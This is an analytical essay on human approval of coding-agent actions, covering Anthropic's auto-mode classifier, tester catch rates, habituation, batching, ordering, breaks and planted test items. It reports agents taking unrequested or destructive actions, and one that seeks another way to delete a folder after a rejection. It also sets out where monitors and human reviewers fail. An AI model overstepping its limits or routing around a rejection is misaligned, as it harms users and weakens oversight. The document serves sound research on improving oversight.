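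Anthropic has since replaced most of these prompts in Claude Code with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a language model) checks each risky action and decides in place of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Most of the evidence on prompts comes from manual approval, the previous default.

### One dangerous command per session

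When Anthropic announced the change of default in August 2026, it published an experiment on how well people catch dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

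The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

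Adding these testers as a second check on the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This decline accounts for only roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If testers had kept the early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands, 36 more than they did.

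Out of every 100 dangerous commands, testers missed 83 early in a session and 95 after 50 prompts, so the decline accounts for only 12 of the 95 later misses. But the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell by more than two-thirds, from 17% to 5%. By comparison, the best estimate for the English mammogram readers was a fall of about 8% in cancers found over 200 cases.

A low catch rate early in the session doesn't rule out habituation, because testers who had used coding agents before may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes". It isn't clear how many had used them. Anthropic's article calls the testers "paid professional testers", while the chart published with it calls them "paid developers".

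### Did individual testers get worse?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose when to show it. Even random timing wouldn't make the two groups comparable, because only testers who get through 50 prompts can see the command that late. People who approve everything quickly probably reach that point more often than people who read each prompt.

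As with the mammogram readers, such a difference between people could create a false trend. Suppose careful testers always catch 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always catch 2%. If careful testers make up 54% of the early group and 11% of the late group, the early group catches 17% and the late group 5%. The real groups probably didn't differ that much, but a smaller difference could still explain part of the fall. Researchers could avoid the problem by giving everyone the same number of prompts and placing the dangerous one at random.

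Differences in the commands are a less likely explanation. If later commands had been subtler, the classifier should also have missed more of them, but its block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Anthropic also hasn't published how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so their discrimination (d′) can't be calculated. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, their overall d′ was about 0.8. If they rejected 10%, it was about 0.2, which is hardly better than guessing. Without this rate, it's also impossible to tell whether testers late in the session were worse at recognizing danger or more reluctant to reject commands. If the rate fell from 3% to 0.5% over the session, a more lenient threshold would explain the whole decline.

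### Low stakes and rare danger

The testers had little reason to protect the files because they didn't own the code and were working in a test environment. Some may have recognized the command as dangerous but approved it because deleting a folder there would do no real harm.

Developers do say they relax in such settings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% catch rate may therefore be lower than the rate for people working on their own projects. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

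People have done much better in experiments where reviewing was the whole task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Many were unsafe only because of an earlier step. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. A conventional prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name.

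In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In one group, 34 people approved or rejected each action.

| Test | Share of harmful or unrequested actions | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
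| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 14% | Not published | – |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with history and consequences | 50% | 76% | 14% | 1.8 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% | 1.8 |

Yan's catch rate would be higher without one harmless case, in which 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but few people would mind. Participants blocked 68% of the other unrequested actions.

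These results suggest that Anthropic's testers did so badly largely because of their situation. In the other two experiments, bad requests were common and participants only had to judge requests. Anthropic's testers were also trying to finish a coding task, and the researchers planted only one dangerous command. In those respects their situation was more like everyday work with an agent, and people miss a larger share of bad requests when they are rare, even when nothing else changes. None of the three experiments had real stakes.

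The information in the prompt also matters. The volunteers who did best in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues saw the user's original instructions, the file's history and a sentence on what the action would do. Their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt. They were also stricter, with the criterion c falling from about 0.75 to 0.19. By signal detection theory, that change accounts for over half of their improvement in catch rate. With only 20 people per version, it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from strictness and how much from better discrimination.

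Some requests can't be judged from their text. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game about approving commands, which people played 40,000 times. Players disputed several answers because of missing context, such as whether the user keeps passwords in a settings file that the agent asks to read. Missing context can't explain most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, however, if the commands were as clearly dangerous as the company says.

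### How good is the classifier?

Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it sells Claude Code and presents the result as a reason to let the agent run with fewer interruptions. Its article doesn't list the commands used in the test. Auto mode targets irreversible and destructive actions, so a test made up of clearly dangerous commands should favor it.

The classifier did worse in an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, a false alarm rate most human reviewers would struggle to match.

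Some of those 52 actions were in the test because an employee had rejected them, so people do catch some dangerous actions in real work. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier missed far more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it didn't check file edits.

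Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database.

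This avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose which mode to work in, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both modes.

### Why users reject plans but not prompts

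Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many users click through prompts without reviewing each command.

Plans give people more to disagree with than single commands do. A user can reject a plan because they prefer another design, want to add a detail or realize they explained the task badly, none of which means they noticed a danger. A plan also contains several decisions. If a plan contained 16 and the user independently objected to each one 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans. Someone who has approved a plan also has good reason to approve the commands that carry it out.

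Developers' reported reasons for interrupting agents support this reading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, so the lower figure doesn't show that developers overlook them.

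The approval rate also leaves out everything that users have chosen not to be asked about. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have either switched the checks off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. If people mostly use these settings for commands they consider safe, the remaining prompts should involve riskier commands than average, which makes a 97% approval rate look worse. But users who dislike interruptions may be the ones who would have approved everything anyway, in which case the remaining prompts go to more careful users.

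### Practitioners, damaged files and session logs

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of developers said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they stopped reviewing altogether when something was due in three hours.

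These answers probably make people look more careful than they are. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, yet Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The test environment would have to be very different from real work for the two figures to be consistent. The survey also asked about changes over weeks or months of use, not within a single session.

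In the other survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable. They suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that developers review less closely as requests accumulate in a session.

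Public reports of agents misusing files suggest another way that long runs of prompts can do harm. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 such reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for them to judge the request (a few reports involved both).

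In most of these 105 cases, nobody was judging prompts at all, so late prompts weren't judged worse than early ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn approval off because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. If they are right, the main harm of a long series of prompts is that people turn approval off, which doesn't appear in any comparison of early and late decisions. Public reports can't establish how common this is, though. Someone who approved a deletion without reading it may not want to say so online, and people rarely report a dangerous command they stopped.

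Session logs show that users often intervene in an agent's work. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work in another 46%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 3% rejection rate for prompts, since one user instruction leads to about nine agent actions on average. The developers had also chosen to record and publish their sessions, and *AgentLogs* (2026) notes that this method favors sessions that went well. Most of the pushback came after the agent had finished its turn, when users could still fix a bad function but could no longer stop a deletion or a leak.

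## Batching an agent's requests compared with asking one at a time

Coding agents usually ask for permission the moment they need it, which interrupts the developer. Software could instead hold the requests and show them in batches. The developer would then need to recall the project's details only once per batch and could compare similar requests. But the queue would be longer, and the agent might wait hours for an answer.

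Batching delays an agent most when each request depends on the answer to the last. If a developer reviews requests three times a day, an agent that needs six approvals in sequence will take two days to get them, but it can get answers to six unrelated requests in one review. Batching therefore suits a cleanup of 60 separate folders better than a deployment where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

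Batching lets a reviewer prepare once for several requests, which is useful if each decision requires a lot of context. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that someone approving an agent's actions has to keep track of its goals, its plan, its current state and what it has already done. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, but the point is plausible. Batching also makes reviewing the main task, which may help, since people who only had to judge requests did much better than Anthropic's testers, though other conditions also differed.

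### Interruptions, notifications and email

*Email Duration, Batching and Self-interruption* (Mark, Iqbal and colleagues, 2016) cites research by Jackson and colleagues in which office workers took an average of 64 seconds to resume a task after an email interrupted it. At that rate, a developer would spend 64 minutes resuming work after 60 separate requests, but only about three minutes if the requests came in three batches, on top of the time spent judging them. The real saving is probably smaller, because a developer already watching the agent has little to resume.

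Most research on batching concerns phone notifications and email, and nearly all of it measures how people feel. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest of these experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India to spend two weeks getting their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all.

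People who received their notifications in three batches a day reported less stress than those who received them as usual (d = −0.56) and felt more productive (d = 0.58). They also unlocked their phones about a third less often, the only outcome that wasn't self-reported. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had almost no other effect. Fitz and colleagues tested more than 25 outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

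If the same pattern held for approvals, batches would have to be hours apart to make the developer's day calmer, and the agent would wait for hours. The participants worried more about missing important notifications when these came in three batches, even though they could open an app at any time to check for something urgent.

The email studies show smaller and less consistent benefits. In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress* (Kushlev and Dunn, 2015), 124 adults limited themselves to three checks a day for one week and checked as often as they could for another. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average stress was 1.46 in the limited week and 1.55 in the unlimited one, and they felt about equally productive in both. Mark and colleagues logged the computer use of 40 office workers for about 12 days each. Those who batched their email rated themselves more productive when they spent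 a lot of time on it, but they weren't less stressed. The workers chose their own email habits, so batching may not have caused the difference.

*For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022) studied a month of email batching at a Dutch financial company. Employees reported less exhaustion at the end of the month, but the effect had faded two weeks later. The most common reason they gave for not sticking to three checks a day was that clients needed them (72%). An agent that can't continue without an answer would put similar pressure on a developer.

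None of these four studies measured whether people made better decisions. *Email Makes You Sweat* (Akbar, Bayraktaroglu and colleagues, 2019) came closest. Its 63 participants had 50 minutes to write an essay and answer eight emails, which arrived either all at once or about four minutes apart. For three of the emails, participants had to find a meeting time that fitted several people's calendars, with rules that determined the best answer. Batching had no significant effect on the quality of those answers or on the number of errors in the essays.

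That result does not rule out an effect. The analysis of the scheduling answers included only about 27 people per group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least three-quarters of a standard deviation. Eight emails are also too few to show what happens late in a long queue. When emails came in a batch, participants who were more stressed answered them faster. This suggests a risk for approvals, because a stressed developer with 60 requests on the screen might also hurry.

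### Judging requests side by side

Seeing options together can change what people choose. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more. Students who saw both tended to offer more to the one with more experience.

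Hsee's explanation is that some facts are hard to judge alone. Students knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but few could tell whether 10 programs was a lot until they saw that someone else had written 70. Similarly, a reviewer may not know whether 40 megabytes is unusual for an agent's upload until they see that its other uploads are all under two.

Seeing requests together may also help a reviewer notice harm spread across several of them, as in the sequences Hossain and colleagues tested.

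Comparing the programmers changed people's choices, but not necessarily for the better, since there was no right salary for either one. In another experiment, Hsee (1998) compared a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces with one that had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set valued it more than people who saw only the larger set valued theirs, but people who saw both valued the larger set more. Here comparison corrected a mistake, since the buyer of the larger set could throw away the broken pieces.

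*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) measured decision quality more directly. In the study, 180 workers did a math or word-search task twice. Another group of 554 people, which included 80 of the workers, acted as employers. Some employers saw one worker's gender and first score, and others saw this information for a man and a woman together. All could take a random worker instead. Employers earned a dollar for every correct answer their chosen worker gave the second time. First scores predicted second scores, but gender did not.

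According to Harvard Kennedy School's results summary, *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, employers who saw one worker at a time followed stereotypes. For the math task, they preferred lower-scoring men to higher-scoring women. Employers who saw two workers together chose by score, which earned them more money.

This is good evidence that comparison can improve a decision, but approving requests is a different kind of decision. An employer has to pick the better of two workers, whereas a reviewer can approve every request in a batch or none. A request can be less alarming than the one next to it and still be unsafe, though the contrast effect can make it look safe. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, cautions that such experiments don't settle whether judging options together or separately is reliable. Batching also wouldn't help reviewers compare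 requests if the software still showed them one after another.

### A model of batch size

A simple model can show what splitting a queue might achieve. It is only an illustration. It starts from the two catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts, and assumes that the catch rate falls in a straight line between request 1 and request 50 and then stays at 5%:

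catch rate at request n = 17% − 12% × (n − 1)/49, for n up to 50

Each request therefore lowers the catch rate for the next one by about a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose an agent has 60 requests and one of them is harmful, with an equal chance of being anywhere in the queue. If the reviewer goes through all 60 in one batch, the chance of stopping it is the average catch rate over the 60 positions, or 10.0%. With three batches of 20, separated by pauses that fully restore the reviewer's attention, the chance is 14.7%.

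The table shows how this depends on the pause. If a pause restores half, a reviewer who pauses after 20 requests resumes as if they had done 10.

| How much a pause restores | One batch of 60 | Two of 30 | Three of 20 | Six of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 10.0% | 13.4% | 14.7% | 15.9% |
| Half | 10.0% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| Nothing | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If a pause between batches does not restore the quality of the developer's decisions, splitting the queue interrupts the developer more often without stopping additional harmful requests. In that case, the best batch is the largest one the agent can wait for.

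Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt the top row. Its testers saw their prompts one at a time, with coding in between, which is equivalent to 60 batches of one in the model. If those gaps had fully restored attention, the catch rate would have stayed at 17% instead of falling. Either the gaps were too short or too busy to help, or the testers had become used to the prompts, which a break only partly reverses. If the fall came only from hasty people reaching the 50th prompt more often, then each person's catch rate is constant and batch size doesn't affect it.

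The breast-screening results lead to the opposite advice. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in the catch rate over 200 mammograms, while the share of women recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. If a reviewer's rate of stopping requests fell in the same way, interpolating linearly between the published points, they would stop about 7.5 requests in one batch of 200. They would stop about 9 in ten batches of 20 if the rate returned to 4.66% after each pause. If they catch equally many harmful requests either way, the extra 1.5 stops are all false alarms, so the single long batch is better. The difference is small and would disappear if pauses didn't reset the rate.

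The right batch size therefore depends mainly on how far a pause restores a reviewer's catch rate, and nobody has measured this for agent requests. In this model, even if a pause restored it fully, using three batches instead of one would stop only about one more harmful request in 21. A reviewer who came fresh to every request would still miss 83% of the harmful ones.

### Sending fewer requests to a tiring reviewer

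Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a different choice, which is how many of an agent's actions to send to a person at all. Software gave each of 125 actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a cutoff ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. Turan didn't test any people. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews follows a formula that Turan assumed:

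r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per review until the 65th, then stays at 20%.

A dangerous action can get through because the software never sent it to the reviewer or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Lowering the cutoff for sending actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Turan tried different cutoffs to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

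| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything lets more harm through in all three cases. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, so it isn't evidence that real reviewers tire this way. The curve also overrates reviewers. It assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing and that even an exhausted one catches 20%, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught at the start of a session. Two-thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous by Turan's labels, far more than in an ordinary queue.

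An extra request can let more harm through than it stops if the catch rate falls with each request. In the straight-line model, adding a request at the front of the queue pushes the others back one place. If one of the next 49 requests is harmful, its chance of being caught falls by about 0.24 percentage points. The reviewer has a 17% chance of stopping the added request if it is harmful. Assuming both would do equal damage, adding the request prevents more harm than it causes only if it has at least a 1.4% chance of being harmful. Most requests to list a folder or run a test fall well below that. But if the catch rate stays flat, as it may have for the mammogram readers, an extra request takes time and adds false alarms without letting more harm through.

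Removing routine requests can therefore help more than splitting the queue. Suppose software automatically approves 40 harmless requests out of the 60. The remaining 20 fit into one batch, with an average catch rate of 14.7% even if pauses restore nothing. A reviewer with half an hour now has 90 seconds for each request instead of 30. The harmful request is also one in 20 instead of one in 60, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. Splitting the queue doesn't by itself change how common harmful requests are or how much time the reviewer has per request.

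The software will sometimes approve a harmful request by mistake. In this model, removal still beats one batch of 60 unless the software approves more than 32% of the harmful requests. The limit is this high only because the reviewer misses so many of them. For a careful reviewer, if the shorter queue raised the average catch rate from 80% to 84%, the limit would be about 5%.

Users don't seem to be good at deciding which approval requests to turn off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python or Node, two programs that can run almost any code. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so software that learns to stop asking about whatever a user always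 approves could make the user's carelessness permanent.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers either. One group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the assistant started work. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond their instructions than people who had to approve every action, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users approved 133 when prompted and 15 ran automatically. This comparison isn't entirely fair to the rules, because people who wrote them saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had asked to decide on case by case. Those who objected most strongly to an action may already have ruled it out.

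An agent can also shorten the queue by asking about the whole task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, describes a system called ACE that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision on an abstract plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and again for the finished pull request. Claude Code's users often reject plans, so they probably read many of them. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated it as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. If the agent later needs to delete something the plan didn't mention, the software still has to ask.

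## Order, breaks and planted tests within a batch

After software collects a batch of requests, someone still has to decide which request comes first, when the reviewer rests and what the buttons do. These choices are easy to change, but the evidence for most of them comes from other kinds of work.

### Which request comes first

If requests appear in the order the agent made them, deletions and deployments usually come last, which is risky if reviewers become more lenient or hurried as they go. Grading in surname order causes a similar problem. Pei and colleagues report that the four largest learning platforms, which hold over 90% of the American and Canadian market, use surname order by default. The researchers recommend random order, which spreads the disadvantage among students without reducing it overall.

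Unlike students, requests aren't owed equal treatment, so it makes more sense to put the most dangerous ones first, when the reviewer is at their best. In the straight-line model of 60 requests, a harmful request at a random position has a 10.0% chance of being stopped. If software ranks the requests by risk and puts the harmful one in the first ten four times out of five, the chance rises to 14.5%, about the same as with three batches separated by perfectly restful pauses. The best experimental support comes from code review, where people found more of the defects in the first file than in the last. Nobody seems to have tested this order on an agent's requests.

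The model doesn't account for how reviewers would react. Once they know the dangerous requests come first, they have good reason to skim the rest, so a harmful request that the software ranked as safe gets the least attention. Each request would also follow a more alarming one, which could make it look milder than it is. Scattering a few risky requests through the rest of the queue would give reviewers a reason to keep reading.

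Grouping requests by kind makes them easier to compare. An upload to an unfamiliar address is easier to notice among 20 uploads to the usual one. Sorting mammograms by breast density made radiologists about 13% faster and very slightly more accurate, but this was sorting within one kind of image, not grouping different kinds. Grouping also carries a risk. After 15 harmless installations, the reviewer may stop judging each one and approve the next simply because it is an installation. Habituation is specific to whatever repeats, so a long run of near-identical prompts is likely to produce it.

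Grouping by kind or ordering at random can also separate steps that are dangerous only in combination, such as copying a password file into a folder and then uploading that folder. It is probably best to keep linked steps together, put the riskiest groups first and shuffle the rest.

### Rest

The largest dataset on breaks comes from Danish schools. Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016), in *Cognitive fatigue influences students’ performance on standardized tests*, analyzed two million tests that children aged 8 to 15 took on computers. The timetable and the availability of a computer room determined when each class took its test, so better students didn't systematically get better times. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day and rose by 1.7% of a standard deviation after a 20- to 30-minute break.

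These effects are tiny. The gain from a break would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 50.7th. Weak students gained more (2.7% of a standard deviation), and the strongest gained nothing.

It isn't certain that rest produced the gain. Sievertsen and colleagues inferred breaks from the usual school day, which they checked by telephone with 95 schools. Most schools have their breaks at similar times, so "after a break" largely means "around ten o'clock or noon", and anything else that helps children at those hours would look like an effect of rest. Sievertsen and colleagues also calculate that scores would rise over the day if children had a break every hour. It is hard to see how recovering from fatigue could do that. (Other papers by Gino have since come under suspicion of data manipulation. Sievertsen states on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors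 report who handled their data, that Gino never had the raw data for this paper and took no part in the analysis.)

Airport security is closer to approving requests. European rules require screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of examining X-ray images of bags. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report that this limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from research on X-ray images. They randomly assigned screeners at one airport to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20, and analyzed four months of work by 41 of them.

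This is the study of baggage screeners mentioned earlier, in which the catch rate fell over long sessions only when the workload was high. (The paper prints a positive coefficient for this interaction, which would imply the opposite, but the rest of the paper describes a fall, so a minus sign is probably missing.) Buser and colleagues cite Meuter and Lacherez, who found a similar pattern in airport records. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request works at less than half that pace, but getting through 200 requests in 20 minutes requires almost double it.

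The screeners in the long sessions could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. But in an earlier simulation, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), one group worked for a full hour while another took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance didn't decline in either group. The breaks made people less distressed, which is a good enough reason to offer them.

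Breaks are even less likely to cure habituation. If a whole night restores only part of people's attention to security warnings, a ten-minute break can hardly do more. To find out which problem it has, a team could assign breaks at random. If reviewers catch more test items after a break, they were probably tired or bored. If they don't, habituation is a more likely explanation, though their performance may not have declined at all.

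### One button or sixty

An approve-all button lets a reviewer approve 60 requests with one click, while stopping a single request takes extra work. Nobody seems to have measured how the button affects the share of bad agent requests that reviewers catch. The closest real example is Cigna, where doctors signed insurance denials in bulk. That case doesn't show how much the button matters, because a doctor who wasn't going to open the files could also have clicked through 50 separate forms without opening them.

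A firmer objection to approve-all is that the log then contains one answer and one time for the whole batch, so a team can't tell whether anyone read request 40. Restricting the button to requests that software has already classified as harmless would limit the damage, but if the software is that reliable, it could approve those requests without human review.

With separate answers, the main design choice is whether to preselect one. In the access-review experiment, preselecting "revoke" mainly made the students stricter.

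Requiring a written reason for each of 200 requests would take 67 minutes at 20 seconds each. Once giving a reason becomes routine, people may also respond like the manager who filled every note with question marks. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" only when the stakes are high, but they don't report any measurements of whether this improves approvals.

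Changing the question reviewers answer may be more promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and others in which people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of saying whether a target was present. The usual increase in misses for rare targets disappeared. Someone still has to decide whether the chosen item is a target, though, and when Gillies and Kosovicheva added that step, the extra misses returned. Asking reviewers to name the riskiest request in a batch would at least make them compare requests, but it probably wouldn't make them much more willing to stop one.

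A plain "no" can also be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. If a reviewer rejects a command that deletes a folder, the agent may look for another way to delete it. In a batch, rejecting the approach could also remove several related requests at once.

### Planted threats at airports

Many airports test their screeners during ordinary work with software called threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

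The planted images measure performance and should also reduce misses by making threats less rare. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Ten percent of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found a larger share of these real targets when the researchers scattered 50 test displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary ones. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, the share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

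Those are high rates of test items. In the T experiment, the test displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. An approval queue with four harmful requests in 200 would need about 61 test items to reach 25%. One test per 50 requests would raise the share only from 2% to 4%, so a team shouldn't expect the same improvement.

The improvement was also specific to what the students had practiced. When all the test displays contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in the later experiment showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the tests, but didn't examine more of each display. If a team plants only dangerous deletions, its reviewers may learn to look for deletions and get no better at noticing data leaks.

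False alarms didn't increase, so Becker and colleagues conclude that the test displays had improved discrimination. But false alarms were so rare, at about 2% or less in the T experiment, that a modest change in threshold would be hard to see. The wider literature suggests that prevalence mainly affects the threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations, but discrimination didn't change significantly. The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high.

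If test items work by lowering the reviewer's threshold for stopping a request, they should also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this happened with the short bursts of frequent targets that Wolfe and others had found effective. Planting four tests in the queue of 200 doubles the number of bad items. If the lenient reviewer from the earlier example (d′ = 2, c = 1) adjusts ideally to this change, c falls by (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. The catch rate rises from 50% to 64%, and the number of sound requests stopped rises from about 4 to 10. Each additional harmful request stopped therefore comes with nine or ten needless stops, which is worthwhile if a leak is a hundred times worse than a delay.

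Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more lenient about rare targets when they received feedback on every answer, presumably because nearly all of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Feedback to reviewers should therefore cover the test items they caught or missed, but not every harmless approval.

Planted tests don't replace a second reviewer. The main result of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* is that inserting planted tests, or catch trials, "does not improve sensitivity over double screening".

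### What the tests cost in trust

Test items work badly if people can recognize them as tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. About a third contained visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. In an approval queue, a planted command to delete a folder the project has never contained would be just as easy to recognize.

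Screeners' scores on planted images still help predict whether they will catch real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of catching the item, which would raise 79% to about 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of smuggled items, so the score is better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

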